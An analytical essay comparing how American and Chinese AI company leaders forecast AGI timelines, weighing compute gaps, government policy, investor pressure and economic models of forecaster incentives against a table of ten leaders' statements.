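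| ByteDance | Consumer apps | The company funds long-term AGI research | None known | None known |

Alibaba, which sells the most cloud computing of the four, has the boldest vision, and Baidu, the search company, has the most cautious forecast. Selling computing might explain Wu's confidence, but four companies are too few to tell, and the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Their businesses also overlap. All four sell cloud services, and by the autumn of 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had competing AI products for office work.

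Wu and Li disagree most clearly about what should come first. Wu wants to build the supply of machine intelligence and expects great products to follow, while Li wants products that earn money for customers before the spending goes much further.

Alibaba's accounts give some support to both. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 45% from a year earlier, to about 48.4 billion yuan, so customers clearly want what Wu is selling. But its capital spending rose 75%, to about 67.7 billion yuan. That is 1.40 yuan of capital spending for each yuan of that revenue, up from about 1.16 a year before. The comparison is rough, because data centres last for years and some of the spending may have gone to other parts of the company.

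Li himself told the Shenzhen summit that token use was high and that the price of renting computing power had risen quickly. This shows the strong demand that Wu's plan needs, but that demand may not last, because companies can pay for AI for a year or two in the hope that it will raise their profits. If profits don't rise, they will probably cut back, which would hurt Alibaba well before 2032.

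## Do Chinese companies name fewer dates than American ones, and why?

Yes, although the difference is smaller than it looks. Among the leaders of the seven Chinese companies, only two appear to have estimated when AGI will arrive. In 2024, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said it could take two, five or ten years, and Robin Li of Baidu said it would take more than ten. Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman each gave several dates in 2026 alone.

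American companies are known for naming dates mostly because of Musk, Suleyman and the heads of the leading labs. Satya Nadella has never named a year for AGI, and Mark Zuckerberg has been no more specific than "in the next few years".

Chinese companies may name fewer dates because many of their leaders think AGI needs a discovery nobody has made yet. This may matter more than the usual explanations, which are that the companies lack computing power, their government cares more about useful applications, their investors want revenue, and their researchers prefer proven problems.

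### Is China racing to AGI?

Kyle Chan, who wrote the Brookings analysis of China's AI industry, argues that Chinese companies talk less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history. He names Liang and Alibaba's Eddie Wu as exceptions. He thinks most Chinese developers compete on efficiency, winning users and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, from September 2025, makes a similar case, contrasting China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

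Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, finds that Chinese technology leaders discuss AGI openly and often, but without the "shockingly fast timelines" of their American counterparts. He mainly doubts that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. If it were, he would expect it to import as many Nvidia chips as it could, take control of the country's data centres and stop companies from giving away their best models. In February 2026 it was doing none of these things.

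ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as an early 2025 debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer cites founders such as Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, who had called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". The Skeptic replies that a government programme for "AGI" was funding data centres with 1,024 chips while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. ChinaTalk thinks the Skeptic wins, especially on government policy, but considers the question flawed because Chinese founders, officials and investors don't all want the same thing.

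Chinese companies' public statements are also a poor guide to whether they are working towards AGI. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) gives two examples. A state-backed lab in Shanghai reported in 2025 that its AI system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, MiniMax reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American labs would probably describe both as steps towards recursive self-improvement, but neither the lab nor MiniMax used the term.

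Qian also finds that many Chinese researchers think of AGI differently, expecting it to come from AI that acts in the physical world, often through robots, and learns from the results. Learning this way is much slower than having AI write better AI software, because an experiment with a robot takes as long as the robot needs to move. A forecaster who includes physical skills in AGI will tend to give a later date, as Suleyman did in 2024. But not all Chinese researchers agree, and Liang wants to leave robots until last.

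Reporting in English covers only part of what these leaders say. ChinaTalk's translation of the January 2026 AGI-Next summit in Beijing includes about half of the 40-page Chinese transcript, and one English translation of Liang's investor meeting left out the question about how long AGI would take. A founder could have named a year on a Chinese podcast and foreign readers might not have heard about it.

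Chinese readers come across dated forecasts, including American ones. A column for the financial site Sina, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Human existential risk and frontier AI research") by 余华莘 (2026), repeats the prediction in the American report *Situational Awareness* that AGI will very likely arrive before 2030.

### The gap, according to Lin, Yao and Tang

At the AGI-Next summit, moderator Li Guangmi asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

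Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the probability was "quite high". He said Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever others have shown to be possible and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. But to lead, China would need its own advanced chipmaking machines, business customers more willing to pay for AI, and more people willing to take risks on new approaches.

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20% and called even that very optimistic. He gave a number only after the moderator pressed him for one.

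Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the popularity of China's open models might be giving people the wrong impression. He thought the gap with American models "might still be widening", because the best American models are mostly closed. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* has a milder translation, that the gap "may not have narrowed".

### Scarce computing power

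Lin estimated that the United States has 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. He also said serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI and others could put huge amounts into research on the next generation of models.

Suppose AGI requires a fixed amount of computing power, and that both countries' supplies grow at the same rate. China will then reach that amount later than the United States, by a delay that depends on the rate of growth:

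| Computing power multiplies each year by | Delay if the gap is 10 times | Delay if the gap is 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

The first row uses the moderator's figure for leading AI companies, whose computing power he said grows about tenfold a year.

The delay could be longer for research. If an American lab uses half of its computing power for research and a Chinese one uses a tenth of its own, a tenfold gap overall becomes a fiftyfold gap in research. With computing power tripling each year, that increases the delay from 2.1 years to about 3.6.

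China's delay would be longer still if export controls slowed the growth of its computing power. Suppose American computing power triples every year from January 2026 and reaches the required amount in January 2029. If China starts with a tenth as much and only doubles its supply each year, it reaches that amount in early 2034.

These calculations imply later dates for Chinese companies, but they don't explain why the companies give no dates at all. A Chinese chief executive who accepted Musk's date of 2027 could add three years for his own company. He could also forecast when any company will build AGI, as Musk usually does. But giving an early date would then mean predicting an American victory, which might be awkward for someone seeking Chinese money or government support.

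The gap between American and Chinese models is also much smaller than the gap in computing power. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the leading American models' advantage shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three, even as Washington tightened its export controls. Tang's warning about closed models is a reason to treat that estimate with caution. Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek was one to two years behind, but even a two-year lag wouldn't stop a company from naming a date.

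Qian suggests that the chip shortage may have a less direct effect, by giving companies a good reason to favour theories of AGI in which chips matter less and progress takes long enough for China's own chips to improve. That fits the interest in robots, which China is good at manufacturing. This explanation is hard to test, because the same researchers might have been interested in robots anyway.

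### Government priorities

The Chinese government mostly wants AI to be useful in factories, hospitals, schools and public services, and its "AI Plus" initiative promotes this. A company that wants government customers or support therefore has a reason to emphasise what its AI can do now. Qian reports that state-backed labs already justify research on AGI by linking it to AI Plus.

The most important official wording on AGI is in the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes the plan as a central guide to Chinese policy through 2030. In Qian's translation, the wording is "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". This sets no deadline, and AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary.

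The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". China's top leaders used it after a meeting in 2023, but a later article in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, explained it as AI that can handle many kinds of task instead of one. Chan thinks most official documents use it in roughly that sense. Qian thinks it means AGI in the 2026 plan, because the plan mentions general-purpose models separately. If she's right, companies working on AGI can now point to official support for their goal, but not for any particular year.

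The government doesn't seem to stop companies from talking about AGI. Wu described a path to superintelligence in a public speech, and Chan notes that MiniMax's founder, who talks openly about pursuing AGI, was invited to meet China's premier in early 2026. Government priorities may make an AGI forecast less useful for winning contracts, but neither Chan nor Qian describes a rule against making one.

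The Party's theory journal, Qiushi, has gone further than most company leaders in describing the dangers of AI. On 16 November 2026, it published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with people's expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China specialist Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and it doesn't call for AI to slow down. Some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

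The essay could make it easier for companies to discuss superintelligence in public. But now that a Party journal has linked superintelligence to a loss of control, founders might also be more reluctant to promise it by 2030.

### Investors who want revenue

Chan writes that belief in near-term AGI helps drive share prices and data-centre spending in the United States. In China in early 2025, an AGI forecast was worth much less to a company. Liang had complained that investors wanted quick returns, and the venture capitalist Allen Zhu had called believers in AGI "delusional". According to the ChinaTalk debate, no major Chinese AI startup was worth more than $3.3 billion, apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. Even Alibaba's record investment plan was about $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2024.

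DeepSeek's success began to change investors' minds. By February 2025, Zhu was saying DeepSeek had almost made him believe in AGI. In 2026, Moonshot's valuation reached $50 billion.

Zhipu sold $4 billion of shares on 9 July 2026, two days before Tang sent staff his "Touch High" memo, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) ("China's most Anthropic-like company wants to move three mountains"). The buyers had paid before they could read the memo, but it doesn't seem to have deterred investors afterwards. On the next trading day after the memo, Zhipu's shares held up while those of Chinese chip companies fell, according to Jiang's *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (2026).

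Impatient investors were probably not the main reason for the missing dates, because neither Tang's memo nor Liang's investor meeting included a date, even once funding was available.

### A preference for proven problems

Yao told the summit that people in China "still prefer to work on safer problems". He said Chinese teams are confident they can master a training method within months once somebody has shown that it works, but they don't know whether long-term memory or continual learning can be achieved at all. Lin made a similar point about investors, recalling that wealthy Americans backed early electric cars despite leaking roofs and even fatal accidents. Yao also thought Chinese labs paid too much attention to benchmark rankings.

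A team reproducing a proven method can estimate when it will finish, which fits the dates Chinese leaders do give. Liang, for example, expected Chinese models to roughly match foreign ones within a year or two. Teams that expect to catch up quickly also have less reason to care when the first AGI appears. Chan finds that people in China mostly don't see AGI as a winner-take-all race.

DeepSeek fits this explanation least well. Yao praised it for caring less about benchmarks, and it is working on continual learning, one of the unproven problems he named. If caution were keeping Chinese companies from naming dates, DeepSeek should be among the most willing to name one, but Liang gave no date in 2026.

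Doubts about today's methods seem to explain the lack of dates better than national caution does. People who think AGI needs an undiscovered method will find it hard to name a year, wherever they work. The first reason Chan lists for Beijing's lack of urgency is doubt about whether today's methods are enough. Americans who don't say when AGI will arrive, such as Nadella and Yann LeCun, have similar doubts. Suleyman's short-term forecasts, by contrast, are for office work.

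This doesn't explain Wu, who is certain that AGI is coming but still hasn't given a date.

### Did the difference narrow in 2026?

Chinese leaders became much more open about AI self-improvement during 2026. In June, Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improving AI. In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

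By November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it could make AI harder for people to oversee (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Yao calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they may expect AI to match people but not to far surpass them soon afterwards, which would make the exact year of AGI seem less important.

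As of September, Chinese leaders also weren't publishing the kind of long essays on AI's future and dangers that American lab leaders do, according to Parekh (2026) in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*. Some of the best-known American timelines come from such essays, including Dario Amodei's "one to two years" and Zuckerberg's "next few years".

In 2026, no leader of the seven Chinese companies appears to have named a year for AGI. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI came closest among Chinese founders, predicting in February that AI would be able to do 90% of human tasks within two to three years. Musk and Suleyman kept naming new dates all year, so although the two countries' leaders now talk about AGI in more similar ways, they differ at least as much as before in whether they name a year.

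## Does a company's market position predict its timeline?

Market position does not predict timelines in this group. Among the leaders of challengers (companies trying to catch up), only Elon Musk names a year less than five years away for AGI-like AI. Among the leaders of hyperscalers (companies with very large data centres), only Mustafa Suleyman does.

The Chinese companies and Suleyman seem to greatly weaken the common suspicion that challengers announce early dates to attract attention and money, while richer companies stay vague. The suspicion looks more convincing if one compares only Musk with Satya Nadella, who would rather judge AGI by economic growth.

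Research on economic forecasters supports the claim that those who need publicity make unusual predictions, but these can be unusually late as well as unusually early.

### Counting the cases

If the hypothesis is right, leaders of challengers should predict AGI, or something close to it, by a specific year at most five years away. Leaders of hyperscalers should give a later date, no date, or a redefined goal, such as Nadella's test of 10% economic growth.

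The table has one main claim for each leader. ByteDance is missing because its leaders have said too little in public to judge.

| Company and speaker | Position | Date of statement | Threshold | Horizon | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Musk | Both | August 2026 | "Anything digital" at a superhuman level | 16 months | Only as a challenger |
| Meta, Zuckerberg | Both | August 2026 | Superintelligence that people can use | "Next few years", no year | Only as a hyperscaler |
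| DeepSeek, Liang | Challenger | May 2026 | AGI that keeps learning | None | No |
| Zhipu, Tang | Challenger | July 2026 | AGI | None | No |
| Moonshot, Yang | Challenger | Probably 2025 | AGI, which may be "a direction" | None | No |
| Microsoft, Nadella | Hyperscaler | February 2025 | World economy grows 10% a year | None | Yes |
| Microsoft, Suleyman | Hyperscaler | December 2026 | Better than people at "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks | About two years at most | No |
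| Alibaba, Wu | Hyperscaler | November 2025 | AI that improves itself and surpasses people | "Far in the future" | Yes |
| Baidu, Li | Hyperscaler | May 2024 | AI as smart as a person | More than ten years | Yes |
| Tencent, Yao | Hyperscaler | June 2026 | None, calls AI a "long-term game" | None | Yes |

Excluding xAI and Meta, four of the eight claims fit. Those two companies are challengers with huge data centres, so they could also count as hyperscalers. If both count as challengers, only Musk's claim fits, and if both count as hyperscalers, only Zuckerberg's does, so the total is five out of ten either way. Calling xAI a challenger and Meta a hyperscaler would raise it to six, but that would mean choosing the labels after seeing the answers.

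Most of the hyperscalers fit simply because hardly anyone names an early year. It's more useful to compare how often the two kinds of company do so, counting xAI and Meta as challengers:

| Country | Challengers' leaders who name an early year | Hyperscalers' leaders who name an early year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| China | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Within each country, a company's market position makes no difference to its timeline. If Zuckerberg's "next few years" counted as a date, the American challengers would lead by two to one, but that lead would depend on one person's choice of words.

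Evidence from other AI companies doesn't support the hypothesis much. Demis Hassabis works for Google, a hyperscaler, and expects AGI in two to three years. Among Chinese startups, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI gives a similar timeline for a lower threshold, but the founder of MiniMax gives no timeline.

The word "redefined" could also be read so loosely that almost nothing a hyperscaler's leader said would count against the hypothesis. Suleyman's forecast, for example, covers only digital knowledge work, so one could say that he has redefined AGI and therefore fits the hypothesis after all.

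### Why publicity might change a forecast

There are good reasons to expect a forecaster's interests to affect the forecast. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) argue that professional economists choose their numbers partly for publicity. Regular clients check a forecaster's accuracy closely, but occasional clients go to whoever did best last time, so a forecaster who is right along with everyone else gains few new clients.

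In the simplest version of their model, the forecasters who name the right outcome share a prize, and the rest get nothing. All the forecasters know the true odds and each other's forecasts. If an outcome has probability *f* and *n* forecasters name it, each can expect to win *f* × *P* ÷ *n*, where *P* is the value of the prize.

Forecasters switch from outcomes with lower expected rewards to outcomes with higher ones until the expected rewards are equal. The number of forecasters naming each outcome is then proportional to its probability.

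Suppose ten AI companies are competing for publicity worth 100 points, and there are three possible dates for AGI:

| Date for AGI | Odds | Companies that name it | Expected winnings for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 5 | 50 ÷ 5 = 10 |
| 2031 | 30% | 3 | 30 ÷ 3 = 10 |
| 2036 | 20% | 2 | 20 ÷ 2 = 10 |

No company can gain by switching dates. One that moved from 2028 to 2031 would share the prize with three others and expect only 7.5 points. But if all ten had named 2028, each would expect 5 points, and the first to switch to 2036, the date it considered least likely, would expect 20.

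So the ten companies can agree about the odds and still announce dates eight years apart. A reader would probably think they disagreed about the technology.

In practice, a company usually also loses something by being wrong. Suppose a company loses 2 points of credibility by naming 2031 and 10 by naming 2036. Six companies then name 2028, three name 2031 and one names 2036, whereas all ten would name the same date if only accuracy mattered.

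When companies differ in how much they need publicity, the ones that need it most make the most unusual forecasts. Such a company should pick a plausible date that few others have named. If most of its rivals say 2028, its best choice could be 2036.

In spring 2024, Musk expected AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, while Baidu's Robin Li put AGI more than ten years away. Both forecasts stood out, and a need for attention could explain either one, but it doesn't explain why Musk's was early and Li's was late.

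### The evidence from economists

Laster and colleagues tested their model on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth, which 129 organisations made between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent forecasters, who rely on publicity to win clients, to stray furthest from the average forecast. They expected industrial corporations to stay closest, because these use forecasts mainly for their own planning.

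Researchers found that independent forecasters were on average 0.82 percentage points away from the consensus, while industrial corporations were 0.37 away. But the type of employer explained only 10% of the variation in how far forecasters strayed, and less than 1% of the variation in whether they were too high or too low. Employers' interests seem to have moved forecasts further from the consensus without making them more optimistic.

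Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) added an opposing motive, the wish to look well informed. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013) combines this motive with the contest for publicity.

Suppose most people expect AGI in 2032, but a company's own research points to 2028. If the company gives both dates equal weight, its honest forecast is 2030. Investors who assume this forecast is honest can work out the 2028 estimate. If AGI then arrives in 2030, as the company expects, that estimate will look two years too early.

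Suppose the company announces 2031 instead. Investors will infer that its research pointed to 2030, and if AGI arrives in 2030, the research will look perfect. So the company can make its private information look better by moving its forecast closer to what everyone already believes. Investors who understand this will stop taking the forecast at face value.

A company competing for publicity has a reason to move its AGI forecast from 2030 towards 2028, because fewer rivals predict the earlier date. It will do so if it cares more about standing out than about its reputation.

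This suggests that an established company such as Microsoft should stay close to the consensus and a challenger should move away from it. But the consensus had changed by late 2026. Some of the leading labs' dates fell between 2027 and 2029, so Musk's and Suleyman's dates were no longer unusual. A later date, such as 2040, would have stood out more.

The theory can explain why a challenger would choose an early date in particular only if optimism is rewarded. Marinovic and colleagues give the example of stock analysts, who may be too positive about companies that are likely to raise money because optimism can win business for their employer. An AI founder has a similar motive, since investors who believe in AGI by 2028 have more reason to buy shares now than investors who expect it in 2036.

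Forecasters may also be rewarded when they make a forecast rather than when it comes true. Laster and colleagues call this the Rolodex hypothesis, after the card index in which journalists kept phone numbers. Journalists and clients want to hear extreme views, so a forecaster can become well known for holding one without being right. This fits Musk better than the shared prize does, because people still report his new dates after he has missed earlier ones. It would also explain why his forecasts are always early, whereas someone trying to win a contest might be early one year and late the next.

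Competition may also make forecasters sound more certain. According to the investment research site CXO Advisory, Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler found in a 2007 paper that competing forecasters do better by stating more extreme probabilities than they believe. AI leaders who give no date often sound very certain. Alibaba's Eddie Wu calls AGI inevitable, and Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that DeepSeek would definitely achieve it. Lichtendahl and Winkler assume that someone will score the forecasts, though. Sounding certain is an even less risky way to stand out when the prediction has no deadline, because nobody can score it.

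All of this research is about forecasts that people could check against official statistics within about a year. AGI has no agreed test, its odds are unknown, and the companies forecasting it are also trying to build it. The models help explain the leaders' motives, but they can't show how far any particular date is from what its speaker believes.

### Four awkward companies

DeepSeek is the clearest problem for the hypothesis, because it is a challenger whose founder was asked about timing three times and gave no date. Liang supplied about 40% of the funding himself, so he may have had less need to attract investors with a date. That explanation doesn't fit Moonshot, which depends on venture capital. Its valuation rose about sixfold in 2026 while its founder was saying that AGI may not be a particular event at all.

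In September 2025, four months before Zhipu's listing, its chief executive said that superintelligence was too vague for a timeline and that AI would probably still have serious weaknesses in 2030. Zhipu presumably had the most reason to impress investors just before selling them shares, but companies are often careful about what they promise before a listing because disappointed shareholders can sue. Musk, however, posted two new forecasts in June 2026, the month SpaceX's shares started trading.

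Alibaba fits the hypothesis in that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gives no date. But he talks about superintelligence as ambitiously as any challenger, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a cautious giant. This makes sense because Alibaba sells computing, and customers will want more of it if they expect AI to become enormously powerful.

Wu's case suggests that "hyperscaler" is too broad a category. Alibaba rents out computing, Meta uses most of its own, and Microsoft earns much of its AI revenue from other companies' models. Grouping companies by what they sell might work better, but with so few of them, nearly every company would have a group to itself.

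Baidu fits the hypothesis as a hyperscaler with a long timeline, but it is also behind in AI, and the hypothesis assumes that a company that is behind wants AGI to sound close to attract attention. Such a company could equally want AGI to be far away, to have more time to catch up. If self-interest explains both Musk's early dates and Li's late one, it doesn't help predict what the next lagging company will say.

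### The same company before and after

Comparing companies mixes up the effects of market position, nationality, leaders' personalities and definitions of AGI. Some of these stay the same within a single company, so a better test is whether its forecasts change when its market position does.

| Event | What the hypothesis implies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's new contract with OpenAI, October 2025 | Earlier dates, because Microsoft can now pursue AGI itself | Suleyman: most knowledge work in 5 to 10 years. Nadella: no year | Suleyman: most white-collar tasks in 12 to 18 months. Nadella: no year |
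| DeepSeek's first outside funding, 2026 | Earlier dates, because it has investors to persuade | "Two, five, or ten years" | No date |
| Tencent hires Yao, December 2025 | No change, because Tencent's position is the same | A month's delay matters little | "Long-term game" |
| Zhipu lists its shares, January 2026 | Unclear | No timeline for superintelligence | AGI is "very long-term", then the top priority, still with no date |
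| xAI joins SpaceX, February 2026 | Later or vaguer dates, because xAI has SpaceX's income | By the end of 2027 at the latest | By the end of 2027 |

Microsoft is the only company whose dates clearly moved in the direction the hypothesis implies. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because much of the change in Suleyman's dates came between November 2025 and February 2026, when the new contract was already in force. He may have needed a few months to adjust to his new role, but AI's rapid progress at coding in that period explains the change at least as well. Nadella worked under the same contract and didn't name a year before or after it took effect.

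Hassabis's contract didn't change, so his forecasts offer a comparison with Suleyman's. During 2026, Hassabis's window went from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. Allowing for the time that passed between those forecasts, his dates moved less than one year closer at the near end and less than two at the far end. Between December 2024 and February 2026, Suleyman's range for knowledge work moved almost three years closer at the near end and more than seven at the far end. Suleyman's forecast changed more, so the change in his contract may have had some effect. But the comparison is rough because the two men were forecasting different things over different months.

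DeepSeek's Liang had the most reason to impress investors while he was still raising money from them, but the forecast he gave them then was less specific than the one he had given two years earlier.

The Tencent case slightly supports the hypothesis. Yao Shunyu came from OpenAI, where leaders talk about AGI arriving soon, yet his message in 2026 was much like Pony Ma's in 2023. Working at Tencent may make people patient, or Tencent may have hired Yao partly because he was already patient.

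We can't conclude much from Zhipu, because going public could have pushed its leaders toward either shorter or longer timelines. Once the company had raised the money, they had less need to generate excitement, but they also had a share price to support. Their ambition changed after the listing, and they have since adopted a definition of AGI that is harder to meet.

Musk doesn't seem to have become more cautious since xAI joined SpaceX. Before the deal, he put the chance that Grok 5 would be AGI at 10%. In September 2026, when someone on X asked him how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he answered that Grok 5 would be AGI, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) ("Musk says Grok 4.9 may match Astra and Fable, and Grok 5 may achieve AGI"). In the same exchange, he thought Grok 4.9 might only equal the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so he expected a very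 large jump from that version to the next.

The deal is a weak test, however. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, so Musk probably needed investors' attention as much as ever.

### Beliefs, personalities and definitions

The simplest alternative explanation is that the leaders mean what they say. In November 2026, shortly after Levent Alpöge released his computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." Investment Watch Blog reproduced the post, and the Israeli site Walla also reported his claim. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that superintelligence was arriving. Both men were praising a competitor's work, so they were probably not trying to draw attention to their own.

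They may still have had something to gain, because excitement about AI tends to help every AI company. Lichtenberg reports that the Nasdaq stock index lost all its gains for the year that week, so a lift in AI shares would have been useful. Musk's post is also hard to square with his August forecast, and he seems to use "superintelligence" for whatever has most recently impressed him. If superintelligence had already arrived, AI should not need until the end of 2027 to master all digital work.

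Former employees offer better evidence of sincerity because they no longer have a company to promote. According to Giella, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, wrote that AI developers sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. But he had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, not at xAI, Meta, Microsoft or any of the Chinese companies.

Samrat X and Sharma (2026) point out in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that AI leaders' warnings can be both self-serving and correct. The dates they predict for AGI can be both, too. In September 2026, Musk supported a slowdown, which would have suited a company that was behind, but the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were ahead, also supported it.

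Leaders could also have formed their views on AGI before they started or joined their companies. Musk was predicting AGI by 2029 before he founded xAI, and Suleyman first forecast short timelines before he joined Microsoft. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to start an AI company, and investors have more reason to back them. Challengers would then have leaders who predict early dates even if nobody changed a forecast to suit an employer.

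People who change employers can help test whether a company's market position affects their forecasts. Yann LeCun doubted large language models at Meta and still doubts them now that he runs a startup. Suleyman's case is less clear. In January 2024, when he still ran a startup, he thought AI would be able to create and run a business within five years. Eleven months later, at Microsoft, he expected AI to take five to ten years to do most knowledge work. The longer forecast fits the hypothesis that market position matters, although the two forecasts describe different abilities. But he then shortened his forecast to 18 months or less while still at Microsoft, so his employer can't explain most of what he has said.

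Musk's temperament may be enough to explain his short AGI timelines. He also gave dates for self-driving cars and a flight to Mars that proved too early, and those predictions had nothing to do with xAI's market position. But his optimism may have helped him succeed as a fundraiser, in which case temperament and strategy would be hard to tell apart.

Definitions affect these timelines at least as much as personality does. No two rows of the first table use exactly the same threshold. Liang already thinks AI is better than people at fully specified work, so he might well agree with Suleyman about many office tasks. But he gives no date for AGI because his definition requires it to keep learning.

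Finally, the statements come from different years. Li's forecast dates from 2024 and Nadella's growth test from early 2025, while Musk and Suleyman made their statements in the second half of 2026, after AI had improved a great deal. Some of the apparent caution at hyperscalers could be because their statements are older. Sam Altman says his view changed in the same period, although Marcus is sceptical because thirteen months earlier Altman was saying that GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could. But better AI doesn't automatically lead people to predict early dates. Liang, Tang Jie and Yao all spoke in mid-2026 and named no year.

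### What position may explain instead

Market position seems to influence the kind of future leaders describe more than when they expect it. Zuckerberg, whose apps have billions of users, wants superintelligence for everyone. Barmann (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Pens Arguably Out of Touch and Self-Serving Manifesto*, reads Zuckerberg's August essay as an argument that Meta's AI will be better for humanity than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Wu, who sells computing, foresees a huge need for data centres. Li, whose company has a search engine and robotaxis, thinks applications matter most.

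Microsoft sells software to employers, who may be reluctant to tell their staff that it will replace them. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, treats Suleyman's June 2026 comments as a retreat from his February forecast, because he now stressed that AI would take over dull tasks rather than jobs. He had mostly changed his emphasis, and the new message was more appealing to a company with thousands of office workers.

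Such matches are easy to find after the fact, which is a reason for some suspicion. Still, they are more consistent than the dates, since each of these four leaders describes a future in which people need a lot of what his company makes.

### How much ten leaders can show

If Suleyman had named no year and Zuckerberg had named 2029, both early dates would have come from challengers, and the hypothesis would have looked much better. Even that would have been weak evidence, because if two of the ten leaders named early dates by chance, both would be among the five challengers 22% of the time.

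The evidence that market position predicts a leader's timeline would be much stronger if all five challengers had named early years and none of the five hyperscalers had. If five of the ten leaders named early years at random, that split would occur only once in 252 times.

The sample is large enough to reject a strong version of the hypothesis. If each challenger had an 80% chance of naming an early year, the chance that at most one of the five would do so is about 0.7%. A weaker version could easily be true. If the chance were 40% for challengers and 20% for hyperscalers, at most one of the five challengers would name an early year about a third of the time.

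These calculations treat the leaders as independent, which they aren't. Yang Zhilin studied under Tang, all of them follow the same news, and the three challengers that name no date are all Chinese. They therefore provide less evidence than ten separate cases would. Even with 1,197 forecasts of the same quantity, Laster and colleagues found that employer type explained only a tenth of how far forecasters strayed from the consensus.

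Marinovic and colleagues discuss a test for economists that compares the forecasts they make under their own names with their anonymous ones. This test would be more useful for AI leaders than asking them again in public, where they would have the same motives as before. If they gave earlier dates in public than in an anonymous survey with the same definition of AGI, and the gap was largest for challengers, that would be good evidence that companies adjust their timelines to suit their position.

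The closest thing to such a test so far is what leaders have reportedly said in private. Musk told xAI's staff in December 2025 that the company might reach AGI as soon as 2026, much as he had been saying in public. Liang's leaked remarks to investors were no more specific about a date than his public ones. Neither man seems to have given a different timeline in private, but leaders also want to impress staff and investors, so these remarks are weaker evidence than an anonymous survey would be.
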